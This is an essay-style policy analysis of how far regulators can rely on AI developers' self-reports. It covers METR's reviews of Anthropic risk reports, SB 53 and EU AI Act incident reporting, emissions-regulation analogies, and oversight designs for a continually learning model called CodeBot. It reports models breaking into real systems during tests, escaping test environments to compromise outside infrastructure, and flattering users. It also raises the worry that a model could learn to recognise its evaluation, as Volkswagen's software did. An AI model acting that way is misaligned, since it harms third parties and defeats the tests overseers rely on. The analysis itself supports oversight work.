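Anthropic's risk reports offer a rare chance to compare a company's account of itself with the views of outsiders who saw more than the public did. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers work for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

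The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Even if every sentence in the public report was true, it could have given readers too favourable a view.

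METR then got much closer access, which Abdullahi (2026) described in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters for any duty that begins when a company decides it has crossed its own threshold. METR had already criticised the previous edition of the report in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, because it thought that edition did not adequately support its conclusion.

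The public still can't fully check METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

Access can also improve an honest company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding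 the fourth case, and a penalty for lying would not have revealed it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees that would disqualify an accountant from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The last objection is hard to answer while access depends on a contract. METR's readiness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence, but a legislature shouldn't rely on that when it could give evaluators a legal right of entry and let someone other than the company choose them.

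### Reports that the law requires

A dispute over SB 53 shows how much a company's own wording can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework required these safeguards because OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it said this one could not. Anyone could read the framework, but OpenAI had worded the requirement ambiguously and held the best evidence about the model's autonomy.

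*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a different complaint, about the framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized the framework as weaker than the company's older safety policy and said it contains no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Because SB 53 binds a large developer to its published framework, a company has a reason to make its firmest promises outside that framework.

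The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of another test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This time OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

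The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. As under SB 53, serious harm that somebody traced to CodeBot's drift would be reportable, but the drift itself would not.

### What regulators may demand

Since August, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model (including its source code), run its own evaluations, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to about $300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives California's Attorney General no comparable right to test a model.

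The AI Office has begun cautiously. Soares reports that in its first formal requests for information, the Commission asked how providers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the office has enough powers but needs more resources, expertise and political support.

Legal experts disagree about whether the office can act on models that are still in testing. CodeBot's released versions would be on the market, but the versions that fail its nightly gate would not, and an official would need to see both to know whether the gate worked. Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can answer a complaint by saying it has switched to another model. CodeBot's provider could truthfully say this every day because the model learns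 nightly.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico published in October would give the government less power than the EU has. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A fourfold rise in help with ordinary malware would almost certainly not meet that standard.

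Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts that it is better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's, which would do more to reduce reliance on self-reporting.

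### Two industries that report on themselves

Regulators in other industries rely heavily on companies' own measurements, sometimes with good results. Under the US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, power stations measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously with monitors in the chimneys and send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. They must regularly test the monitors against a reference method. If a monitor fails, the company must fill the gap in the data with estimates that become less favourable to it as the gap grows. A plant that emits more than its permits allow pays an automatic penalty for every excess tonne, and compliance has been close to complete.

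Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how self-reporting can fail. Carmakers ran the official emissions tests on their own cars and reported the results. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls while it ran. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with the software before confessing in 2015. Neither penalties nor whistleblowers had stopped it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on the road with portable equipment.

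The power stations' monitors record everything that comes up the chimney, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what the test looked like. CodeBot's nightly test is more like the one Volkswagen faced, because the provider knows when it happens and CodeBot itself might learn to recognise it. A regulator could supplement it with a random sample of that day's real requests to CodeBot, chosen afterwards and with customers' details removed. It could also copy the rule on missing data and count any night without a complete log as a failed test, so that the provider would gain nothing by losing records.

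Self-reporting by CodeBot's provider is tolerable if outsiders can take some measurements themselves and missing evidence counts against the provider. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it requires nothing equivalent to the monitors that measure emissions in a chimney.

### The designs compared

The table below assumes that the provider hosts the system, files hashes of the system's versions and logs, and must admit inspectors. The sanctions for the EU rule come from the AI Act, and the others come from the specimen clauses.

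| Design | Trigger | Who holds the evidence | Outside check | Remaining dependence on the developer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change plan | A failed test, or a change outside the plan | Provider | Sampling the product's answers | Medium | Release counts as unassessed |
| EU rule on planned learning | A harmful change or new purpose that the plan doesn't cover | Provider | Very little | High | New assessment and fines |
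| Procedure licence | A departure from the procedure, or an unsafe system | Provider | Sampling the product's answers | High | Suspension of the licence |
| Limits on speed and distance | An early release, or a decline from the baseline | Anyone for speed, provider for distance | Change detection | Low for speed, medium for distance | Halt to learning |
| Snapshots and rollback | The regulator's order | Provider, with hashes held by the regulator | Comparison with recorded answers | Low once the regulator gives the order | Suspension of the service |
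| Deployment duties | A new tool or permission, or 500 new notes | Provider and deployer | Records of the systems it contacts | Medium | Ban on acting on outside systems |
| Periodic inspection | The calendar | Inspector | Sampling the product's answers | Low for the current version, medium for the past | Halt to learning |

The EU rule is the hardest to check without the provider's word because, for most high-risk uses, the provider writes the plan, assesses it and decides whether each change falls within it. An authority can demand the plan only if it has a reason to. A procedure licence depends almost as much on the provider, because the regulator needs to know what happened every night of the year, and reruns or planted versions cover only a few of those nights.

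Compliance with change plans and distance limits depends on test results, which are easier to verify than conduct. The regulator can supply the questions and require proofs for a sample of the replies, but it still relies on the provider to draw a fair sample of customers' instances. A speed limit on weight changes requires almost no trust, since an outsider can monitor it for a few dollars a year, but it does the least to stop drift.

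The regulator can use hashes to confirm that the provider has kept the right copy of the model for a rollback, and recorded answers to check that customers are getting that copy. The weak point is detecting when a rollback is needed. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them, but they would be unlikely to notice a slow rise in answers to other people's harmful requests.

Deployment duties are easier to check because more than one party has evidence. If the security firm's CodeBot attacks a company that never hired the firm, that company's records may show the attack. The provider and the firm also keep separate logs, and each has an interest in blaming the other. But if both are willing to accept a false permission, an inspector might never learn of it.

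An inspector who arrives unannounced can measure the current system directly. To check earlier versions, the inspector depends on the copies and logs the provider kept. A customer's instance may also have disappeared between visits.

### When users hold the weights

If the bank runs its own copy of CodeBot and lets it learn, the bank holds the evidence, and outsiders have no public interface to test. An inspector could still visit, and the bank could file hashes and logs as the provider did, so the ratings needn't change much, though they would measure dependence on the bank instead of the provider. This works for a bank, which is used to inspectors, but a regulator could hardly visit thousands of small firms.

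The baseline is easier to check when anyone can download the weights than when the model is hosted. Without the developer's permission, any researcher can confirm the file's hash, run every test on it and repeat the tests years later. The developer also can't quietly replace the file, because other people have copies.

Later learning is almost impossible to check. On a hobbyist's computer, a change plan, a licence, a limit on drift or a quarterly inspection would depend entirely on the hobbyist's word, and compliance with a rollback order would be voluntary. The only outsiders likely to notice a change are the online services that the hobbyist's copy of the system contacts, and they would not see what it had told its owner.
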